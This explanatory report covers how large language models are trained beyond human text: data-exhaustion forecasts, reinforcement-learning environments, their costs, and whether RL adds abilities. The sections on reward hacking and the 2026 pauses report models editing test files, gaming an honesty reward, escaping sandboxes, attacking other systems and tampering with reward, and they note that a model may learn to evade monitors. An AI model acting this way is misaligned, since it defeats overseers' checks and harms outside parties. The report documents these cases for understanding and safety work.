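# Sources of capability gain in training large language models beyond human-generated data

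## Why do developers look beyond text that people have written?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. For years developers improved these models mainly by making them larger and training them on more human-written text, such as web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. That still works, but the supply of such text grows slowly, and developers now put much of their effort into seven other sources of improvement. They build software environments in which a model practises tasks and receives scores. They write rubrics, which list criteria for marking a response, and evaluations, which test where a model is weak. They train models on synthetic data, which is text that a model or a program has written or rewritten. They build world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an action. They also train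 models on images, video and sound alongside text, and look for ways to let a model keep learning after release, which researchers call continual learning.

### What each stage of training takes in

Training runs in stages, which differ most in the data they need. Pretraining is the first and longest stage. Software splits text into tokens, each about 0.8 of an English word, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model to make the token the writer used more probable. Almost any text will work, because it already contains the correct next token and nobody has to label it. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes the raw material as the whole web or a massive portion of it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, lists public web data and licensed data as its sources.

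Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but may answer a question with more questions, since many web pages continue that way. To address this, developers use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate the responses. This dataset is far smaller than a web crawl and much more deliberately chosen.

In reinforcement learning (RL), developers supply only a task and a grader, with no example response to imitate. The grader may be an answer key, a set of unit tests or another model. The model makes several complete attempts, called rollouts, and the grader scores them. Training then makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely, so the model writes its own training text at this stage. When a program can check the result, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

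Recent models go through all of this. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI's technical report on its model, describes pretraining on 15.5 trillion tokens, followed by post-training that includes RL in real and synthetic environments. DeepSeek trained its V4 models (2026) on more than 32 trillion tokens, then used SFT and RL to train a separate expert for each field. It then merged the experts by distillation, which means training one model to reproduce the outputs of others.

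### How much human text there is

The best-known forecast of when human-written text will run out comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. In the first version, *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and projected that training runs would use it up by 2024. In a revision with the same title, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) raised the estimate to about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and moved the date to between 2026 and 2032.

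Two findings account for the change. The first version assumed that high-quality text was about half web pages and half curated material such as books and papers, but carefully filtered web text turned out to train models better than curated collections. This multiplied the usable stock by five. Text can also be reused, which multiplied the stock by another two to five. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that training on the same text up to four times is nearly as good as training on fresh text.

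For their revised estimate, Villalobos and colleagues used Google's index, at roughly 250 billion pages, as a proxy for the searchable web. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about 4 bytes. After accounting for the uncertainty in each figure, they got a median of 510 trillion tokens. They judged that 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to train on after removing duplicates, and that training on the same text repeatedly has the effect of increasing the data three to five times. Middle values of 20% and four times give about 400 trillion tokens.

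On the demand side they averaged two projections. One simply extends history, in which the largest datasets stood at around 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had grown 2.4 times a year. The other starts from computation. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations (FLOP), and the efficient balance is about 20 tokens per parameter. Put N = D/20 into that and the data requirement for a compute budget C is

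D = √(20C/6).

Training with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP therefore requires about 400 trillion tokens, the whole stock. The median estimate for reaching that point was 2028. Developers often train smaller models on more data than this balance would give, because smaller models are cheaper to run. If they use five times the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters, the date moves up to 2027, and if they use a hundred times the ratio, it moves up to 2025.

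Waiting for people to write more text is unlikely to end the shortage. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), web text grows by about 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold. By the same formula, the data requirement rises with the square root of compute, so the amount of text needed doubles every year.

Paying people to write more text would be expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Private messages and closed social platforms hold perhaps two quadrillion more tokens, but using them would violate the writers' privacy and delay the exhaustion of human text by only about a year and a half. A growing share of new web text is also written at least partly by AI. *Model Collapse* (2026), from The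 AI Downside, a website critical of the technology, reports a Pew finding that over a third of web pages published since ChatGPT's launch show signs of AI authorship.

### Has the forecast held?

It is too early to say whether developers will run out of public human-written text, and some of the evidence that would settle the question is secret. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, keeps the estimated stock of this text at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ tokens and estimates that training datasets grow by a factor of 2.7 each year. It concludes that frontier training runs could use up all of the text before 2030.

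Published dataset sizes are well short of that. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) gives about 1.8 trillion training tokens for Meta's Llama 2 and 15.6 trillion for Llama 3. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives 33 trillion for the larger DeepSeek V4 model, about a ninth of the central estimate of the stock. Growth of 2.4 times a year from 10 trillion in 2024 would have reached 58 trillion by 2026, so DeepSeek at least is behind the trend. But if its datasets grew at 2.4 to 2.7 times a year, they would reach 300 trillion in a little over two years, around 2028.

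Growth in training compute suggests a similar date. In an overview, Epoch AI puts the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 (released in July 2025), at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is a hundredth of the level at which the text would run out. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI measures, training runs would reach that level in just under three years. This predicts text use only if developers continue to devote the same share of compute to pretraining as before, and Epoch AI expects some compute to move to RL, which needs much less human text.

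Outsiders cannot properly check any of this. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audited the documentation of 41 releases with public weights. Of these, 37 met the criterion for data size, but only three met the criterion for what kinds of material the data contained. DeepSeek's releases fell from meeting six of the 24 criteria to meeting three. So an outsider cannot tell how much of those 33 trillion tokens people wrote, or how often the same page recurs among them. The audit does not cover the leading closed models.

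Some people think the text has already run out. TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'* reports that Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, claimed in a livestream that AI training had exhausted the sum of human knowledge, and that this "happened basically last year". His claim looks far wrong on the 2024 estimate of the stock. The 2022 estimate gives it some support, since Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens passed that estimate's limit of 10 trillion in 2024, as predicted. Training continued anyway because the limit had rested on too narrow an idea of which text was good enough, which is a reason to be cautious about the newer limit too.

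A shortage of text is only part of the motive. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the pause in the growth of pretraining to a shortage of chips and to cheaper ways of turning compute into performance. A developer with plenty of unused text would still have switched to RL if it improved models more per dollar.

### A matter of degree

"Beyond human-generated data" is a loose phrase, because the training it describes still depends on human work. DeepSeek R1 was an early model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cites an estimate that its reasoning training used tens of millions of tokens of human-generated problems with checkable answers, from which the model generated trillions of tokens of text. That is roughly a hundred thousand generated tokens for each human one. But people had written the problems, and the model had first learned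 from an enormous quantity of human text. The other sources also depend on people, who write the tasks, often at considerable expense, and either write the graders and rubrics or train the models that write them.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, became superhuman by playing against itself, with no human games to learn from. Educating Silicon's *Where is the world rich in feedback?*, a blog essay written soon after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, explains why this is hard to repeat. The rules of the game are a perfect simulator that takes little compute to run, matches are short and usually have a winner, and the opponent is always about equally strong. AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft, needed human games to get started. Cicero, which played the negotiation game Diplomacy, had to stay close to human behaviour during self-play because success depended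 on cooperating with people.

### Where the new information comes from

It is not obvious why a model should learn anything from training on its own text if nothing else is involved. Something has to supply information the model lacked. Educating Silicon's essay allows for two ways of getting new information, which are search against a verifier, which uses compute to produce information, and contact with the world. A slightly finer division is more useful for comparing the seven sources.

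In much of mathematics and coding, a program that checks answers supplies the training signal. A model proposes many proofs, most of them wrong, and proof-checking software such as Lean picks out the valid ones. Each check provides little information, though. A rejection does not show how to correct the attempt, and a pass-or-fail grade provides at most one bit of information on average. It provides a full bit only on tasks the model passes half the time; on a task the model passes 1% of the time, the average is about 0.08 bits per attempt.

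The outside world can also provide feedback, through laboratory results, sales figures or users' clicks, but this feedback is often slow or expensive. Data in another modality, such as a photograph of a kitchen, may contain details that nobody wrote down. Distillation can give a student model knowledge that a stronger model already has, so by itself it helps a developer who is catching up more than one who is ahead.

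The remaining source is computation alone, which can work out the consequences of what a system already has but cannot reveal facts about the world that are missing from the data. In principle, as the essay observes, a system could start from axioms and reinvent all of mathematics without consulting anything else.

In practice these sources of gain are hard to tell apart. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) describes two models of 8 billion parameters, each limited to 10 billion tokens of source documents and trained for 40 billion tokens. One was trained on four passes over the documents, and its performance levelled off. The other was trained on a single pass, with generated reasoning added to the documents, and it kept improving, most clearly in mathematics. The added reasoning may have helped the model learn more from the same text, but some of the gain may be distillation if the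 model that wrote the reasoning had learned from much more than 10 billion tokens.

### Measuring a gain

Pass@k, a measure that helps with this kind of question, is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If a model solves a problem in 1% of independent attempts, the chance that it fails 256 times in a row is 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 8%. Its pass@1 on that problem is therefore 1%, and its pass@256 is about 92%.

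Suppose RL raises the success rate on a problem from 1% to 50%. A user who asks once is now 50 times as likely to get a correct answer. Yet pass@256 rises only from 92% to nearly 100%, because the model could already find the solution given enough attempts and a way to recognise the correct one. Progress on a problem the model never solves, where pass@k is zero for every k, would be much better evidence of a new ability.

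A model can also earn a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. For instance, a model rewarded whenever a program passes its tests may rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program.

### What would make a gain last

A real gain may still matter little in the long run if it doesn't carry over to tasks unlike those in the training. Educating Silicon's essay notes that o1 improved enormously in mathematics and code but hardly at all in writing, and its author suspected that developers might have to work through the world's fields one by one. That judgement was based on a single early model, but if it held generally, the work needed for progress would grow with the number of things people want done.

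A gain should also keep growing as developers invest more. Many methods help at first and then level off. For example, when text is scarce, developers can enlarge the model while keeping the dataset fixed. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this can substitute for up to a hundredfold increase in compute before it plateaus.

Finally, developers can reuse tasks, graders and cleaned-up text when they train the next model. They replace their models often, and when they pretrain a new one from scratch, they lose whatever existed only in the old model's parameters. They can also reuse a model's judgements if they record them. For example, Meta had Llama 2 label examples of good and bad text, trained classifiers on the labels, and used the classifiers to choose Llama 3's training text.

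## How does a reinforcement learning environment improve a model?

An RL environment consists of the actions a model can take and the software those actions affect, such as a file system, a code repository or a copy of a website. Developers supply it with tasks, each made up of a prompt and a grader that scores the model's rollouts. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI developers for an Epoch AI newsletter published in January 2026. They note that people in the industry use "environment" and "task" loosely, and that vendors often build and sell the two together.

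### One task from start to finish

Suppose a Python library for handling dates miscounts the days in some years. An engineer takes the repository as it stood just before somebody fixed the bug and puts it in a container, a packaged copy of a working computer system that can start thousands of times in the same state. The prompt describes the bug much as a user would report it, and the model has tools to read files, edit them and run commands. The grader is a set of unit tests, short programs that each check one piece of behaviour. Some of the tests fail on the broken code and should pass after the repair. Others already pass and should still pass afterwards, so the model can't earn a reward for a repair that breaks something else.

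Eight copies of the container now run in parallel, with one rollout in each. In one rollout, the model finds that the code treats 1900 as a leap year, corrects the condition, runs the tests and stops. In another, it edits the wrong function and stops without fixing the bug. The grader awards 1 to a rollout that passes every test and 0 to any other. In this example, two of the eight succeed.

Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for R1, according to Patel and Kourabi (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*. GRPO compares each rollout with the others on the same task and gives it an advantage:

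A = (r − μ) / σ

A rollout's advantage is (r − μ)/σ, where r is its reward, μ is the group's mean reward and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight rollouts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the two successful rollouts and lowers the probability of those in the six failures, in proportion to these advantages.

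A model can learn to reread an error message or rerun the tests after an edit without being told to. If rollouts that include those steps succeed more often, RL makes the steps more common. But RL assigns credit crudely. In its basic form, it gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so an unnecessary step on the way to a correct repair becomes more likely along with the repair itself. Such accidents cancel out only over many rollouts, which helps to explain why RL needs so many of them. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, cites a study in which generating rollouts took more than 70% of the time spent on RL.

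An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO saves memory by using the group's average reward instead of a critic. Patel and Kourabi expected the large developers to stay with their own private variants of PPO, so the arithmetic above is a good guide to published methods but only a rough guide to what those companies run.

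### Why difficulty has to be right

If all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the task, though the developer has still paid to run the rollouts.

For a task with pass rate p, the chance that k rollouts include at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At a 2% pass rate, that chance is about 15% for 8 rollouts, 73% for 64, and 92% for 128. This is consistent with what several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted: tasks with a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. Rare successes also carry more weight. If one rollout in 64 succeeds, its advantage is +7.9, while each failure's is −0.13.

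Tasks also become less useful as the model gets better at them. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. GRPO can still learn from the task at that point, because about 94% of groups of eight would contain both successes and failures. At a 95% pass rate, about two in three groups would contain only successes. The better reason to discard a task at 70% is probably that the same compute would improve the model more if spent on a harder one.

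Developers therefore want tasks of varying difficulty. A model may learn to solve tasks it now always fails after training on slightly easier ones, especially if the tasks require similar skills. But a pass rate of zero may also mean that the task is broken. A vendor can check for this by having a person attempt the task without seeing the answer.

RL looks more data-efficient than it is because its training questions are so carefully selected. Patel and Kourabi note that one stage of training for Alibaba's Qwen-3 used fewer than 4,000 questions with answers. Each question had to be new to the model and as hard as possible while still within its ability, and the set had to cover many subjects. Finding such questions takes a lot of filtering and many trial runs. Developers also have to repeat the work for a stronger model, because different questions will be hard for it.

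### Where environments come from

Training on mathematics needs little more than problems with checkable answers, and often no environment at all. Training on coding needs a working repository, which engineers can prepare by hand or with an automated pipeline. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how such a pipeline built SWE-rebench, a large collection of Python tasks. The pipeline starts with about 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from 30,000 public repositories. It keeps those that resolved a described problem and added or changed tests. A language model reads each project's files and writes installation instructions. The pipeline then runs the tests before and after the human fix, and keeps the task only if at least one test fails before the fix, every failing test passes after it, and nothing else breaks. This leaves 21,336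 tasks, about one for every 21 pull requests.

SWE-smith gets more tasks out of each repository by adding bugs to working code. It has a model write subtle errors into functions or undo real fixes, makes mechanical changes such as removing a loop, and combines several small bugs into harder tasks. It keeps only bugs that make at least one existing test fail. Real pull requests provide bugs that programmers actually made, while artificial bugs can cover the whole codebase. Kourabi and Patel think the leading developers probably use both. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub. Private code is valuable for the same purpose, and ChinaTalk reports that vendors spend heavily on companies' repositories, whose history records both the bugs and the engineers' repairs.

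To train models on office work, developers need copies of applications such as shopping sites, spreadsheets, Slack or Salesforce. Vendors build these copies, and a single one can support hundreds of tasks, such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom flat for certain dates. They can also link several copies, so that a model halfway through a programming task might receive a message in the imitation Slack requesting a different feature. Quality varies a great deal. One researcher at an AI developer told Barber and Denain that many vendors have a model hastily build a buggy website that is useless for training.

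Developers can also use successful rollouts from an environment as examples for SFT. SFT needs only one good attempt at a task, whereas GRPO needs a mixture of good and bad ones. According to one founder, developers behind the frontier tend to prefer SFT because large-scale RL is hard to set up.

### What environments cost

Barber and Denain's interviewees said that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, with rare and complex software tasks reaching $20,000. Kourabi and Patel put the price of a website copy at about $20,000, while one of Barber and Denain's interviewees gave a figure of around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like Slack. Two founders said that exclusive rights cost four to five times the ordinary price, which is about what a vendor would give up if it could otherwise sell the same product to four or five customers.

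The compute used to train on a task can cost more than the task itself. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on compute per task during training, so a cheap but faulty task may waste far more than its price. Mechanize has an interest in persuading customers to pay for quality, but the reasoning would hold even if the true figure were half as large.

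Barber and Denain cite a report in The Information that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. At the usual prices, that would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. This spending would still be small compared with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on research and development compute in 2026.

ChinaTalk more recently estimates that American companies sell roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data to Chinese developers, though environments make up only part of that. Some vendors depend on these sales much more than others. ChinaTalk cites reports that Chinese customers provide half of AfterQuery's $100 million in annual recurring revenue, but only 2% of the revenue of Mercor, a much larger vendor, in the second quarter of 2026. Some Chinese developers reportedly buy exactly the products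 that American ones have already tried, so they don't have to pay to find out which environments are bad.

An environment can be reused for later models, but it loses value as its tasks become too easy for them. Eventually, a strong general model can also produce the examples, or even build a similar environment, for less than the vendor charges. ChinaTalk points out that this encourages vendors to sell to as many customers as they can while the environment still has value.

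### Why it isn't enough that a task is checkable

Models have improved more slowly at computer use (operating websites and applications as a person would) than at coding, even though it is easy to check whether a model has, for example, ordered the right item from a shop. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, argues that this is because a domain must be "grindable" as well as easy to check, meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel from the same starting point. A thousand agents can work on identical copies of a repository, but they can't all practise checking out on Amazon's real website, because Amazon will detect and block them.

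GRPO compares each rollout's reward with its group's average, which is a fair standard only if every rollout faced the same problem. If one agent's shop has run out of stock and another's has not, the difference in their rewards is weak evidence of which agent acted better. If a developer can run a task only once, the average is that rollout's own reward, so its advantage is zero. A critic like PPO's would avoid the need for a group, but it must learn from many attempts.

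Dwarkesh Patel acknowledges other difficulties with computer use. Models see much less good visual material than text in pretraining, and an hour of video takes up about as much of a model's working memory as a million tokens of text. Kourabi and Patel add that the tasks can last for hours and that websites interrupt them unpredictably with tests meant to keep bots out. So slow progress alone doesn't show that replayability was the main obstacle. A better test would compare a model's progress on applications that developers have copied well with its progress on similar ones that they haven't. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to train ChatGPT Agent, which suggests that it expected copies to help, but the purchases don't show how much the training helped.

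Dwarkesh Patel expects computer use to improve quickly once coding models can build faithful copies of applications. His argument is stronger for work that nobody can copy. A company can't rerun a court case a thousand times with slightly different arguments, and it may take years to learn whether a business plan was good. Developers are betting that skills practised in many replayable environments will carry over to such work. Patel considers this an open question. He also suggests that models might someday practise in simulations they have built themselves, but he calls this much more speculative.

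### When a model beats the test instead of the task

Unit tests check only what their author thought to check. Many fixes may pass them, including badly designed ones, and a model trained with RL learns to pass the tests whether or not the code is good. Reward hacking is a worse problem. An outside evaluator found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would edit the test file so that every test passed. Other models have looked up the solution online or found the human fix in later versions of the code that an engineer had carelessly left in the repository.

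Each of these tricks has a fairly simple remedy. The grader can run a fresh copy of the tests that the model could not edit. Engineers can delete the later versions of the code and block internet access. They can also hide some tests, so that a program written to recognise the visible ones fails on the rest. But designers tend to learn of a loophole only after a model has used it. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, and one founder said that checking for it takes "many many iterations".

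Impossible tasks are especially harmful. An honest attempt at one always scores 0, so only rollouts that cheat can earn a reward. If one rollout in 64 cheats successfully, GRPO gives it an advantage of +7.9, the same as it would give a single legitimate solution. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that environments that are open to cheating, or impossible without it, contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour in its models.

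Anthropic's account also shows how hard it is to keep flawed environments out of training. In February 2026 the company discarded three days of RL on Claude Mythos Preview. After training on tasks that mentioned a reviewer, the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that didn't mention one. It had also learned to add excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. By spring the company was building environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty configuration. Automated monitors had caught some flawed environments earlier, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

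To find out what such flaws can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that it knew to be hackable. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox, the closed-off system it was running in, and attacked simulated computers belonging to other organisations. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that rewarding cheating can lead to more dangerous behaviour, but it doesn't show how much harm flawed environments do in ordinary training, where most of the tasks are sound.

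### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to real computer systems in three incidents, also during evaluations. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies named their RL environments as a source of the problem. None of these incidents happened during RL training, but training can teach models this behaviour, and it runs in sandboxes that may have similar weaknesses.

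According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks and then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back some larger RL runs for longer and restarted a large frontier run on August 28. In another statement, OpenAI acknowledged that securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks and built a classifier to catch models that probe or try to escape them. The classifier had to be designed carefully because a model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it may learn to avoid the monitor. By August 31 most of Anthropic's RL had resumed, but some high-risk environments remained closed until staff could review them. *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, a LessWrong commentary, stresses that neither company had stopped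 entirely and argues that the pause in RL mattered more than Anthropic's pause in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic later postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, but UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that no safety incident caused the delay.

OpenAI soon had to pause training again, after a research model used a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access. The public learned of the new pause on September 25, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws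 that let them escape their sandboxes and reach the live internet.

OpenAI made repairs and resumed RL on its frontier models on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This time it blocked internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier that year. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

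## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or bring out those the model already has?

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from tasks it always fails, so many researchers suspect that RL mostly makes models more reliable at what they could already do sometimes. Others think RL can teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before.

### The two positions

According to the reweighting view, RL makes a model more likely to produce good solutions that the base model could already produce, so the base model would solve the same problems with enough attempts. According to the expansion view, RL also lets a model solve problems that its base model would not solve in any practical number of attempts.

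The word "practicable" matters because a language model gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability, however small, so even a terrible model would eventually write a correct proof if it had unlimited attempts. Researchers can therefore test the expansion view only against a stated number of attempts.

The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If RL only raises the probability of answers the base model can already produce, the base model should catch up with the trained one when both have hundreds of attempts. If RL adds abilities, the trained model should keep its lead, and it should often solve some problems that the base model never solves in many attempts. The reasoning also has to be sound, because a model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right answer.

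RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a base model solves one problem with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.01, and RL changes these probabilities to 0.95 and 0. Pass@1 is the average of the two, so it rises from 0.255 to 0.475. With 256 attempts, the base model is almost certain to solve the easier problem and has a 92% chance of solving the harder one, so its pass@256 is about 0.96. The trained model never solves the harder problem, so its pass@256 is 0.5. RL nearly doubles the success rate for a user who asks once, but the base model does better for anyone who can make five or more attempts and recognise a correct answer.

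### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to versions that other teams had trained by RL on mathematics. The trained models did better on a single attempt, some by nearly 30%, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark once the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts.

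Yue and colleagues also found that the base models gave a reasonable probability to the solutions the trained models wrote. Six RL algorithms performed about equally well. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, did increase the number of problems a model could solve given many attempts, so pass@k can detect new abilities when there are some.

The obvious objection is that base models may be guessing. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce a given answer at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest correct answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved. On AIME it had one for five out of six. These checks support their conclusion,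 though six problems is a very small sample. They also report the same crossover in coding, where it is hard to pass unit tests by guessing. Wen and colleagues pressed the objection further. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary of that work, marking the reasoning as well as the final answer can change the result of the comparison.

Another reply is that the models had not trained for long enough. Liu and colleagues made this argument in *ProRL* (May 2025), which reported that prolonged RL widens the range of problems a model can solve. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, offer a reason why this might happen. They analyse a single choice of token and show that the expected change in token v's score is

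E[Δz(v)] = η π(v) [(1 − π(v)) A(v) − Σ π(u) A(u)],

where π(v) is the token's current probability, A(v) is its advantage, η is the learning rate and the sum covers all the other tokens. Because the whole expression is multiplied by π(v), a token that the model writes once in 10,000 times barely moves at first, however good it is. Meanwhile, more familiar successful tokens become more probable and the model's range narrows. Later, as a familiar token's probability approaches 1, its growth slows, and a rare but better token can gain at its expense.

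This account predicts that RL will narrow a model's range first and may widen it later. The range can widen only if the model still samples the rare token sometimes and that token leads to success more often than the familiar one. If the familiar token nearly always works, the rare one can improve on it only slightly.

### Fewer strategies, and sometimes more solved problems

The most detailed comparison comes from Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems, and a second version of Qwen on those problems plus 5,000 coding problems. Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions, so it isn't strictly a base model. Training lasted 200 steps, with 16 rollouts on each of 512 problems per step. They then sampled 1,024 responses to every question on six benchmarks to measure how many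 problems each model could solve.

Qwen's results after training on mathematics alone were mixed:

| Benchmark | Pass@1, before and after RL | Pass@1024, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 73.0% → 87.1% | 97.8% → 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% → 25.8% | 63.1% → 63.7% |
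| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 36.7% → 46.0% | 100.0% → 97.5% |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% |

Several of these changes at 1,024 attempts mean little. GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test with four options, so random guessing would get almost every question right at least once within 16 attempts. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, and each year's change comes from two of them. Before training, Qwen had solved one of the two problems it lost in 2024 only three times in 1,024 attempts, and the other only once. Neither year's change is significant in Cheng and colleagues' own statistical test.

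The changes on some problems are much too large to be due to chance. One CodeContests problem asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. Qwen solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts before training. The version trained on coding never solved it, because all its programs ran too slowly. On a problem about switching on lamps, training raised the number of successes from 0 to 74. Overall, the trained version solved 12 programming problems that the original had not, and failed to solve 22 that the original had.

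BoxNet provides the best evidence that reinforcement learning adds abilities. In its puzzles, the model must plan how to move boxes to their targets, a task neither model had practised. On one puzzle, Gemma went from 0 successes in 1,024 attempts to 749. Its earlier success rate was probably below 0.29%, since a higher rate would have produced at least one success 95% of the time, so training multiplied the rate by at least 250 or so. Across the benchmark, Gemma solved 30 of the 100 puzzles instead of 16, but its pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3% because it became less reliable on puzzles it could already solve. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that every gain in pass@1 lowers pass@k, but Qwen improved on both in BoxNet, so any such loss doesn't have to show up in a benchmark's average.

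Training on mathematics also made the models worse at some other tasks. Qwen's score for using tools fell from 30.9% to 22.7%, and its score for following instructions fell from 66.2% to 59.6%. Gemma's score for using tools, however, rose from 43.3% to 52.6% after training on the same problems. In one of Qwen's failures, the model could still do the task and made exactly the right tool call, but it then spoiled the answer with a new habit of generating made-up conversation and repeating the call.

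To find out how the reasoning had changed, Cheng and colleagues had a language model sort Qwen's responses to 240 questions by their main strategy, or solution route. Doing a calculation by hand and doing it in code counted as the same route, while algebra and exhaustive search counted as different ones. The average number of routes among 16 responses to each question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. However, 12.7% of the trained model's responses followed a route that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question.

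The narrowing is fairly clear, but the 12.7% is weak evidence of new strategies. A route that the base model takes 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses. A second batch of 16 base responses would therefore also contain some routes missing from the first, and the 12.7% would suggest new strategies only if it exceeded that share.

Cheng and colleagues explain both gains and losses by separating the choice of a strategy from its execution. Under their assumptions, RL retains the strategies that training favours most, keeps their relative frequencies from the base model, and suppresses the rest. If a model uses strategy A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and training favours A and B, their shares become 67% and 33%, and C disappears. The model becomes slightly more likely to solve a problem that needs B, but it can no longer solve one that needs C. Gains can also be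 much larger. If training favours only two strategies, each of which the model uses 0.1% of the time, both rise to 50%.

So even the BoxNet result does not prove that RL created a strategy, but the theory cannot rule out that possibility, because it assumes a fixed set of strategies from the start.

### One token in 25

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined how individual token choices contribute to the gain from RL. RL had raised Qwen3-4B-Base's pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the base model write each solution, but substituted the RL model's most probable token wherever it differed from the base model's, which happened at about 4% of positions. This combination scored 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain (95% interval: 77% to 109%).

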